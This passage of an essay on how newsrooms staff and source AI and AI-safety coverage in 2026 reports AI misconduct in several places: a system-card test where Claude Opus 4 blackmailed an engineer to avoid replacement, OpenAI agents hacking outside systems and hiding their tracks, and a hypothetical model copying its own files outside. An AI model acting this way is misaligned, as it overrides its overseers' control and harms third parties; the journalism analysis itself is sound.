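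Smaller outlets tend to have one specialist. In October, Canada's Globe and Mail hired Murad Hemmadi to cover AI, according to *Globe and Mail hires Hemmadi to cover AI* (Roush, 2026). At his previous employer, The Logic, he had written about AI companies, their investors, government policy and the effects on people and economies. TIME divides roughly the same subjects among five correspondents. In September, the American business magazine Inc. hired Aaron Mok to cover AI, according to *Inc. hires Mok to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). Other AI reporters depend on outside money, and *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a new source of it.

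In October, Semafor, a news site founded in 2022, made Reed Albergotti its first San Francisco bureau chief and launched an AI video and podcast series, as Katz (2026) reported in *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast*. It has since advertised for a technology reporter to concentrate on AI. Open Assignments' *Technology Reporter*, a listing on a journalism jobs board, describes the job as covering the money, power and politics reshaping the industry.

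Vox set up Future Perfect in 2018 to cover problems its editors considered important and neglected, and the section has written about catastrophic AI risk alongside pandemics, global poverty and factory farming. Its reporters can write about human extinction without finding a business angle. However, the section is more like a magazine than a news desk, because it publishes more analysis and explanation than breaking news.

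Many of the autumn's hires were experienced reporters moving from one newsroom to another. The Times gained two reporters and The Information lost two. TIME recruited from The Guardian and the Post. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, became a contributing writer at The Atlantic, according to *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026). Counting only the announcements overstates how fast AI reporting is growing, because employers rarely announce that they are leaving a job unfilled.

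### What changes with the desk

A reporter's desk affects which questions they ask first. Suppose a frontier lab discloses that during a test, one of its models copied its own files to an outside server before staff stopped it. The table below shows how reporters on five desks might begin covering this invented example.

| Desk | First question | Usual sources | What might get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
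| Business | Will this delay the next release or cost the lab customers? | Executives, investors, analysts | How the test worked |
| Technology | Does the same model run a product people already use? | Company engineers, press officers, rivals | Researchers outside the industry |
| Politics | Will anyone call a hearing or change a bill? | Legislators, aides, lobbyists | Anything the parties agree about |
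| Science | How did the testers set this up, and can others repeat it? | Academic researchers | Who at the company approved the test, and why |
| National security | Could a hostile government steal or use the model? | Serving and former officials | Risks that involve no foreign enemy |

A good reporter on any of these desks could eventually ask all five questions. The first ones still matter, because on a busy day the reporter may have time for only those.

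Most of the jobs advertised in late 2026 were on business or technology desks. That makes commercial sense, since AI companies were taking in and spending enormous sums and many readers need to know about AI for work. As a result, the reporters with the best sources inside the labs will mostly have editors who judge a story partly by its importance to investors. A story about a cancelled safety test is much easier to pitch to such an editor if the cancellation delays a product.

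Science desks seem better suited to stories about testing, and they already cover space, which involves a similar mix of engineering and private money. Open Assignments' *Multimedia Reporter, Space* lists a job on the New York Times Science desk covering both NASA and private companies like SpaceX. The reporter will cover launches, mission milestones and "anomalies", the industry's word for things going wrong. An AI reporter could cover model releases and failed tests in much the same way, except that a model can fail a test without anyone outside the company knowing, unlike a rocket that explodes in public.

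Reporters on politics and national security desks would have better access to governments. A politics desk would probably follow legislators' disagreements, as Bennett's indexing rule predicts. A national security desk would be well placed to report on cyberattacks and military AI, but its sources often can't speak openly. It may also treat an AI accident as important only if the accident gives another country an advantage.

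### A specialist desk or AI training for everyone

Some editors might prefer to teach every reporter enough to cover AI on an existing beat instead of setting up an AI desk. A health correspondent already knows how hospitals buy equipment and which doctors will speak frankly. An AI specialist sent to report on a faulty diagnostic program would have to learn that first. As AI spreads into courts, schools and armies, a separate desk could also become responsible for a large share of the news.

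The New York Times closed its environment desk on similar reasoning, and its climate coverage shrank. AI safety seems more likely than most AI subjects to lose coverage this way. A health correspondent would clearly cover a faulty diagnostic program, but nobody on an ordinary beat would naturally read a 200-page system card or ask why a lab has stopped publishing a particular test. These stories also take a beginner longer, because a reporter has to know, for example, whether the researchers instructed a model to misbehave before deciding whether its misbehaviour is alarming.

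Training every reporter takes a lot of staff time. If a newspaper gave each of its 200 reporters two days of training, that would use 400 working days, or nearly two years of one reporter's time at 220 days a year. The newspaper would have to repeat some of the training regularly because AI changes quickly. Many of the reporters would cover AI only a few times a year and would forget most of what they learned.

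Reporters on a specialist desk may come to share their sources' assumptions, and colleagues elsewhere may stop looking for AI stories because they think the desk is covering them. The best arrangement for a large newsroom is probably a small group of specialists under an editor who can also commission stories from other desks and check the technical claims in them. Health and education reporters would then keep the stories they understand best. TIME's structure is fairly close to this, although its team also has to report on the whole AI industry.

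A small newsroom can afford only one AI reporter, who will spend most weeks on local companies, jobs and schools, so it will need to take safety stories from a news agency. Assignments at Reuters therefore affect many more readers than those at a single newspaper. If an agency's correspondents report mainly for investors, the smaller papers that rely on it will also print an investor's view of AI.

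### Would these beats last?

If the beat is AI in general, TIME does well on the first two of the four tests for a standing beat. It has named reporters and an editor, and Jacobs and Altman describe a "significant investment", without giving a figure. A newsletter published every weekday would satisfy the test of output between events. The team is too new for anyone to apply the replacement test. If the beat is AI safety, TIME fails the first test because no reporter is assigned to it, and the other three hardly matter.

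Reuters appears to be replacing Stephen Nellis, a technology correspondent in San Francisco. He left the agency on 6 November 2026 after a decade and quit journalism, according to *Tech reporter Nellis departing Reuters* (Roush, 2026). On 1 December, Reuters was advertising for a technology correspondent in the same city. It did not describe the job as his, but the timing fits. Reuters sells news to financial firms that need it for their work, and customers of this kind also kept Bloomberg's foreign bureaus open. The Reuters technology beat therefore looks secure, whether or not it includes stories about safety.

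A newsroom can lose this expertise quickly. Layoffs at the Washington Post in February 2026 cut the combined technology, science, health and business staff from 80 people to 33, according to figures from Post reporter Drew Harwell in *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*. The technology desk lost 14 people, and the layoffs affected reporters who covered AI. Overall, the Post lost nearly half its newsroom, more than the third it first acknowledged, according to CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026).

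As with climate and health, the Post's editor named technology a priority, but the paper still dismissed Caroline O'Donovan, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post laid off one third of its staff* (2026). O'Donovan covered Amazon, the company founded by the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos. Before the cuts, an outsider reading the Post's staff list could reasonably have concluded that its AI coverage was strong.

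TIME's memo deserves the same caution. Editors write such memos when they have money to spend and want credit for it, and they seldom publish one when a beat lapses. Job notices have the further weakness that the employer may never fill the post. The notices quoted here also lean heavily towards American business journalism because Talking Biz News covers that field. They describe what an employer hoped a reporter would do, which may differ from what the reporter writes. Weinberg, for example, may write mostly about Anthropic's safety tests.

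Checking the bylines a year later would be a better test. If TIME's five correspondents, or their successors, are still writing about AI at the end of 2027, the beat will have kept its funding through at least one annual budget. A fall in AI companies' share prices would be a harder test, because it would reduce both demand for AI business news and sponsorship for AI events.

### What an editor and two reporters would cost

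Several employers publish pay ranges that can be used to estimate the cost of a small AI safety desk in a large American city. Open Assignments' *Editor at Large, Opinion, A.I* lists a New York Times job at $160,000 to $180,000. The job is a senior opinion post, so it may pay more than a news editor's job. The estimate uses the midpoint of the range, $170,000.

The table uses $125,000 for reporters, which falls within four advertised ranges. Reuters offered $72,000 to $132,000, according to Open Assignments' *Technology Correspondent (Level 1 Journalist), Reuters*, and Semafor offered $120,000 to $175,000. The Times offered $113,271 to $136,000 for a space reporter. The Washington Post offered $120,000 to $165,000 for a reporter on how information and beliefs spread, according to Open Assignments' *Information and Influence Reporter*. The table's other figures are all assumptions.

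| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One editor | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Two reporters | $125,000 each | $250,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 30% of salaries | $126,000 |
| Travel | 12 trips at $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Legal review and records requests | 100 hours at $500 | $50,000 |
| Equipment, databases and court records | $8,000 per person | $24,000 |
| **Total** | | **$650,000** |

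The legal budget covers having a lawyer read drafts and seek documents. It would not cover defending a lawsuit, which could easily cost more than everything else in the table.

Now suppose a digital subscription costs $10 a month and the newspaper keeps 80% of that after card fees, taxes and customer service. Each subscription then brings in $96 a year:

subscriptions needed = $650,000 ÷ ($120 × 0.80) ≈ 6,771

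The number of subscriptions needed to fund the desk depends more on their price than on the journalists' pay. With the lowest salaries in the published ranges, the desk would cost $499,200 and need 5,200 subscriptions. With the highest, it would cost $793,000 and need 8,261. If most new subscribers paid an introductory price of $4 a month, the original desk would need almost 17,000 of them. A specialist publication charging $400 a year would need only 2,032, which helps to explain why detailed AI reporting often appears in expensive publications with few readers.

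These have to be extra subscriptions, from people who would otherwise not have joined or would have cancelled. For a newspaper with a million digital subscribers, 6,771 is about 0.7% of the total, and for one with 200,000 it is 3.4%. If a third of these extra subscribers left every year, the desk would have to attract about 2,250 replacements a year to stay even. The newspaper would also struggle to prove that the desk had brought them in, because people seldom subscribe for one subject.

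An editor could avoid most of the expense by reassigning three journalists already on staff. New spending would then total $80,000, mainly for travel and legal review, and 834 subscriptions would cover it. The newsroom would lose the coverage those three journalists used to produce.

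## Where reporters get information about AI safety

Even a newspaper with an editor and two reporters covering AI safety would depend on a few companies for most of its facts. Those companies run the models, do most of the testing and employ most of the people who know when something has gone wrong. Reporters learn about the companies from press officers, employees, published documents, outside testers and courts, and each source leaves out different information.

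### Press offices and arranged visits

The easiest way for a reporter to get inside a frontier lab is by invitation. Early in 2026, TIME's Harry Booth spent three days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers to find out how the company was using its Claude models to build their successors. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth thanks an Anthropic press officer for "a willingness to provide deep access" and for never avoiding hard questions.

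A visit to an AI company lets a reporter hear how its leaders reason and watch some of the work. But the company chooses the dates and the rooms, and usually the people reporters meet, so visitors can't tell what they have missed. According to The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?*, outsiders could enter only two of the ten floors Anthropic occupied.

Booth's story changed when the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. He and his colleague Billy Perrigo called defence officials and people who knew both sides of the negotiations, so their cover story combined arranged access with information that Anthropic's press office didn't control.

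TIME's August cover story on OpenAI also relied on access to the company. Readers knew that OpenAI had cooperated, but not on what terms. Listing the requests the company refused would help readers of such stories.

Press offices also announce incidents, but on the company's timetable. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of OpenAI's had attacked other people's computers. They had earlier hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. Until it has them, reporters who wait for its announcements will be late on some of the most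 important stories.

### Current and former employees

Employees can describe what a company would rather keep private. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to report on a political dispute inside OpenAI. Messages like these are good evidence because people wrote them to each other as events happened. But whoever leaks them decides which ones a reporter sees, and the messages don't include what people said in meetings.

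Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees had another reason to keep quiet, which very few people outside the company knew about. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led a team researching how to control AI far more capable than people. Neither said much at first about what had gone wrong.

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Vox, 2024), Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, explained why they might be so discreet. The agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, according to a passage preserved in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part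 of their pay, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Piper also cited the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, who had said publicly that he gave up a large sum to leave without signing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after the story appeared. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He said he hadn't known and was "genuinely embarrassed". His reply confirmed Piper's central claim and made a new one that she could check.

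Piper obtained more documents, and Vox published a second story a few days later. A separation letter required departing employees with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, and Altman's signature was on related company documents. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers gave the employee only seven days to decide. Vox put the letter online so readers could compare its wording with the executives' statements.

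Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month earlier. That message also leaked to Vox, according to an extract that the blogger Hasnain reproduced. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew. This goes a little too far, because chief executives sign papers they haven't read, but the signatures do show that Altman had the chance to know and that the threat was in the company's formal paperwork.

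OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the first story. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw, it promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, and it dropped them from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from existing promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

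Piper did this without the company's cooperation. She needed former employees who would risk losing a great deal of money to show her papers they were not supposed to mention, and an editor who would publish while the company disputed parts of the story.

The change did not free people to say everything they knew. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of racing recklessly to build AGI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said "some employees believed" that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality agreements still covered much of what the group knew, according to its letter, which may explain the lack of detail but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a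 source has nothing more to say or isn't allowed to say it.

### What employees risk by talking

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information by sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three said this was a pretext and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied it.

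Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to keep that secret, since it could help a hacker. Whether or not OpenAI was right about these three people, their colleagues will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

Whistleblower law does little to protect an employee who wants to talk to a reporter. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, explained that California protects employees who disclose information to the government or inside their own company. The state doesn't protect disclosures to private groups or the press, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to safety groups.

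The California Legislature's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists the people an employee may safely tell: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include reporters. The law's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Other staff have to rely on older whistleblower laws.

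A careful employee could still use the law to help a reporter by reporting a problem to the attorney general. The reporter might later learn from someone else that state officials were asking questions. Other employees resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, which gives reporters a source they can name, but one who no longer sees what happens inside the company.

### System cards and safety policies

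Reporters can read system cards without anyone's permission. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to expose the affair, even though the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

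News organisations around the world reported the model's blackmail. Many readers will have missed Anthropic's explanation that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. But the developer decides which tests to run, which results to include and how to describe them, so even a 200-page system card can leave out the most important experiment.

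Reporters can also write about a missing card. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, reporters noticed that the company had not published a model card, its name for a similar document. Google published one about three weeks later.

Companies also revise their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its policy to state that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reporter new to the subject could easily have read this as a routine qualification.

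### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Outside evaluators can sometimes check what a lab says about itself. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI allowed two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate for six days. Critics thought the groups got too little time and access. Korbak, whom OpenAI later fired, has said that he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation.

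METR could give reporters better information than a press statement, but OpenAI decided how long METR had access and what it could examine. Reporters covering an evaluation also need to know which version of the model the testers used and whether the company could remove anything from their report.

Government institutes offer reporters expertise and official standing. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding was specific enough for other researchers to test. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, and its secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign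 AI. A reporter could cite the figure and mention the department's interest in the result.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, largely under voluntary agreements with the companies. It can learn things journalists can't, but it has to keep some of them private so the companies continue cooperating.

### Courts, securities filings and hearings

Lawsuits can give reporters information that companies won't volunteer, because a company can ignore a reporter's question much more easily than it can ignore a judge. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival lab, sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026, according to headlines collected on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page.

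Some of the most useful evidence came out months before the trial. In a deposition that became public in late 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Journalists had been trying for two years to find out why the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, and Sutskever was one of the members who had voted to do it.

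Lawyers, however, ask for documents that help their client win, and judges can seal the rest. Musk's interest in damaging a competitor affects which memos the public gets to read, though it doesn't make the memo less authentic. The same caution applies to collections assembled by campaigners. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups combined legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to argue for reform. Such a collection saves a reporter weeks, provided the reporter checks the originals.

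Reporters can generally learn more about money than about safety from securities filings. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion, and journalists worked out that OpenAI must have lost more than $11 billion in three months. Such losses matter for safety if they push a lab to release models sooner. But securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, who may profit from a product that endangers other people. Lawyers also list even unlikely risks, so a warning about dangerous AI in a filing is weak evidence that the executives are worried.

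Reporters can get safety information directly from legislative hearings. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a US Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Reporters could quote this as sworn testimony from a named witness. But legislators choose the witnesses, and each legislator usually has only a few minutes for questions, so hearings are often better for finding sources than for establishing facts.

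### What the new laws make public

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives reporters a regular supply of records by making some voluntary disclosures mandatory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish their safety policies, which the law calls frontier AI frameworks. If they make an important change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card.

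Frontier AI developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reporters can't use a public records request to get these reports, employees' complaints, or the companies' regular assessments of risk from models they use internally. The state may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or other agencies, but it must strongly consider trade secrets and security first.

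New York and Illinois have chosen similar arrangements. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it. Incident reports there are also exempt from public records requests, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text dropped earlier proposals for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

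| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **Public documents** | Safety policies, risk summaries for new models | Safety policies, reports on new models | Similar documents, plus redacted audits |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Incident reports open to the public** | No | No | No |
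| **First anonymised summary of incidents** | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| **Whistleblower protection in the law** | For certain staff, through official or internal channels | None | For certain staff, through official or internal channels |

Illinois will probably give reporters the most new material. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any important failure to comply and the company's explanation for it. California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

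The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer pays for the audit, may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, and makes the redactions. Illinois and California require companies to explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, so reporters can at least compare the explanations from year to year.

Incident reports are confidential, which weakens the prediction from Fishman's theory that new reporting rules would produce more stories about incidents. Unlike police reporters, who see a log of burglaries, AI reporters will see an annual total with the companies' names removed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may help reporters follow trends, but to find out what happened at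 a particular lab, they will still need a leak, a victim or a cooperative press officer.

California legislators justified keeping these reports secret by arguing that disclosure might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That argument is reasonable for an unfixed security hole but less convincing years later, and the law sets no date for releasing old reports.

Many worrying events would not need to be reported. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's hacks, according to NPR, but lawyers could dispute whether that meets these conditions.

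State officials may also depend on journalists to find out about violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the state would be relying partly on reporters who can't read its files. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher quoted by CalMatters (2025), thinks the law's effect will depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

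A less obvious provision of SB 53 could help reporters every week. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including outside official filings. A large developer that made such a statement to a newspaper could face a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Press officers may respond by saying less, but a written question about a particular safety test is now more awkward for a company than it was in 2024.

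### How this compares with foreign policy

When a frontier lab runs an internal test, usually nobody else is involved, so reporters can ask only the lab about it. Foreign policy reporters can usually ask several governments. The other country's diplomats will often give a different account of a negotiation than the State Department does, and allied embassies may have a third. Labs also hold nothing like the State Department's old weekday briefings.

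During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, AI reporters could briefly work as diplomatic reporters do, because two powerful institutions disagreed and people on both sides would talk. Attacks by AI agents also give reporters sources outside the lab, since the victims know what happened to their own systems. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations, any of which could be a source.

The new legally required documents are harder to withdraw than briefings. The State Department could stop its regular briefings without asking Congress, but a company can't stop publishing its safety framework in California because it dislikes the coverage. Congress could still override the state laws, and reporters can't ask a document follow-up questions as they can at a briefing.

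### Access and favourable treatment

Critics of technology journalism suspect that companies trade interviews and early demonstrations for favorable coverage. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* attacked Kevin Roose's New York Times column about an OpenAI demonstration in May 2024, mainly for basing sweeping claims about the chatbot's emotional abilities on a show put on by its maker. A Pixel Envy post with the same title added that the demonstration was "a commercial".

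These are fair criticisms of a column, but they don't show that anyone made a bargain. Three weeks later, Roose wrote the Times article in which Kokotajlo and other insiders accused OpenAI of recklessness. The obvious difference between that damaging article and his soft column was his sources. This fits Vicsek and colleagues' finding that articles citing only people with a stake in a product mostly emphasised its benefits.

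Karen Hao's experience is better evidence that companies punish unwelcome coverage. In 2019, OpenAI let her spend three days in its office for MIT Technology Review. Her article, published in February 2020, described a secretive and competitive company that didn't live up to its public ideals. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. She kept reporting on the company through current and former employees, and later published a book based on interviews with about 260 people. A reporter who had to file every day might have found it much harder to work without access.

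Companies can put pressure on the employer as well, as OpenAI did when it complained to NBC about the outside funding of a reporter.

Reporters can have access to a company and still hold it to account. In February 2026, at about the time of Booth's visit, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its precautions were adequate. The news was unflattering for a lab known for caution, but Anthropic's executives discussed it with the magazine. This benefited the company because they could explain their reasons in the first story most people read.

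A newsroom can make the exchange less tempting by assigning more than one reporter to a lab. If one cultivates the executives while another works with former staff and court files, an angry press office can't shut down the coverage by ignoring one of them. Editors can also refuse conditions that would weaken a story. Labs often show reporters a new model before its release, on condition that they publish nothing until a set time. Accepting the delay does little harm if the reporter may show the company's safety claims to independent researchers beforehand. If the lab forbids that, the newspaper would do better to publish a day late.

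## How the press reported the extinction warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning reached the news from X, where the 27-year-old announced late on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", perhaps before the end of the decade.

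Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with him. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come in the next few years, and that senior staff tended to worry more than junior staff.

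### From X to the evening news

The Wall Street Journal reported the story within hours, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. On 9 September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) covered the three researchers' posts together, and general news outlets such as PBS and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the resignation.

Politicians joined in almost at once. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

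The story grew again when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. On Monday 14 September, NBC's breakfast programme *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!", according to Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026). AI also led the evening news, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). David Muir began an edition of ABC's *World News Tonight* with President Trump's dismissal of the fears as a "hoax".

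By then the news was largely about a president disagreeing with three chief executives. Coxon's claim was no better supported than it had been the previous Tuesday, but Bennett's indexing rule predicts that reporters will find a dispute like this easier to cover than a researcher's opinion.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, but Lichtenberg counts at least four similar earlier warnings since 2023, several from more senior people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw his post in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing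 AI development.

Part of Lichtenberg's explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Polls first found majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of respondents in two surveys opposed having a data centre nearby. A public already annoyed with AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. The July cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also gave people a recent example of AI acting against instructions.

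He also considers an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so an editor couldn't treat the size of Coxon's audience as evidence that he was right or wrong. Both explanations are also much easier to offer in hindsight. The same hostility to data centres existed in August, when no warning about AI reached 100 million views.

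### How much coverage there was

Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles about these warnings. Most accounts instead report how many views Coxon's post received. Hopkins put the number at 104 million on 9 September, and Forlini (2026), Fortune's senior AI reporter, put it at more than 150 million a day later. But a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

A baseline exists for AI news in general. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud, a free news analysis tool, and found that AI stayed at around 10% of news coverage between January 2025 and June 2026. Repeating this search for the autumn would probably reveal little about coverage of the extinction warnings. If about 3% of AI articles mention existential risk, as Allaham and colleagues found for 2022 to 2024, those articles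 are 0.3% of all news. Five times as many would raise AI's share only from 10% to about 11%. A useful count would require searching for words like "extinction" and checking by hand how the articles used them.

The most intense coverage seems to have lasted about two weeks. By 24 September, Karl Bode, a critic of the coverage, was already describing the tail end of the news cycle. Two weeks is long enough to qualify as a media storm, if coverage stayed high throughout.

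The press continued to cover the subject afterwards. The New York Times featured Nick Bostrom on an opinion podcast on 1 October and Daniel Kokotajlo in its magazine on 26 October. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, published in The Irish Times on 6 December, O'Connell (2026) complained about technology companies' warnings, the latest of which concerned cryptography. AI warnings were therefore still a regular subject for features and columns three months later, but without a count it is impossible to say how much of September's volume remained in late November.

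### Specialists and general reporters

On the first day, specialists and general reporters wrote rather similar stories. Fortune's technology reporter, Nolan (2026), led *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* with Coxon's accusation in his own words. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) led with his resignation and his appeal to colleagues to rethink their work. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentioned in its opening sentence that people inside and outside the industry had raised the same concerns before. That background was especially useful to newcomers, and it appeared in a story for a general audience.

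Television did worse, at least in the clips its critics chose. Savannah Guthrie of NBC asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, and he answered "Extremely worried". Muir attributed the figure of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher". He seems to have confused Coxon, who had resigned, with Hubinger, who had not. The mistake left out the main reason to report the number, which was that a serving head of safety research had given it. Both quotations come from Fox News, which was arguing that the networks were spreading panic, so they are not a fair sample of the networks' coverage.

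Even a newsroom with several AI reporters could get details wrong. Axios opened its story by saying that all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity this decade, but Hubinger had given a figure for the next ten years, which run to 2036. The story quoted his exact words a few lines later.

Forlini's article reads as if she had seen many such warnings before. She described "another doomsday AI post" that would leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, and complained that Coxon had not explained how people should respond. Covering the subject every day had taught her to ask for something more useful than another alarming quotation. It may also have made her tired of the subject, as can happen to reporters on any beat.

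These are only a few of the hundreds or thousands of stories, but they suggest that format mattered at least as much as expertise. No matter who writes it, a television introduction can fit one frightening number but not the conditions attached to that number.

### Did the press repeat claims without evidence?

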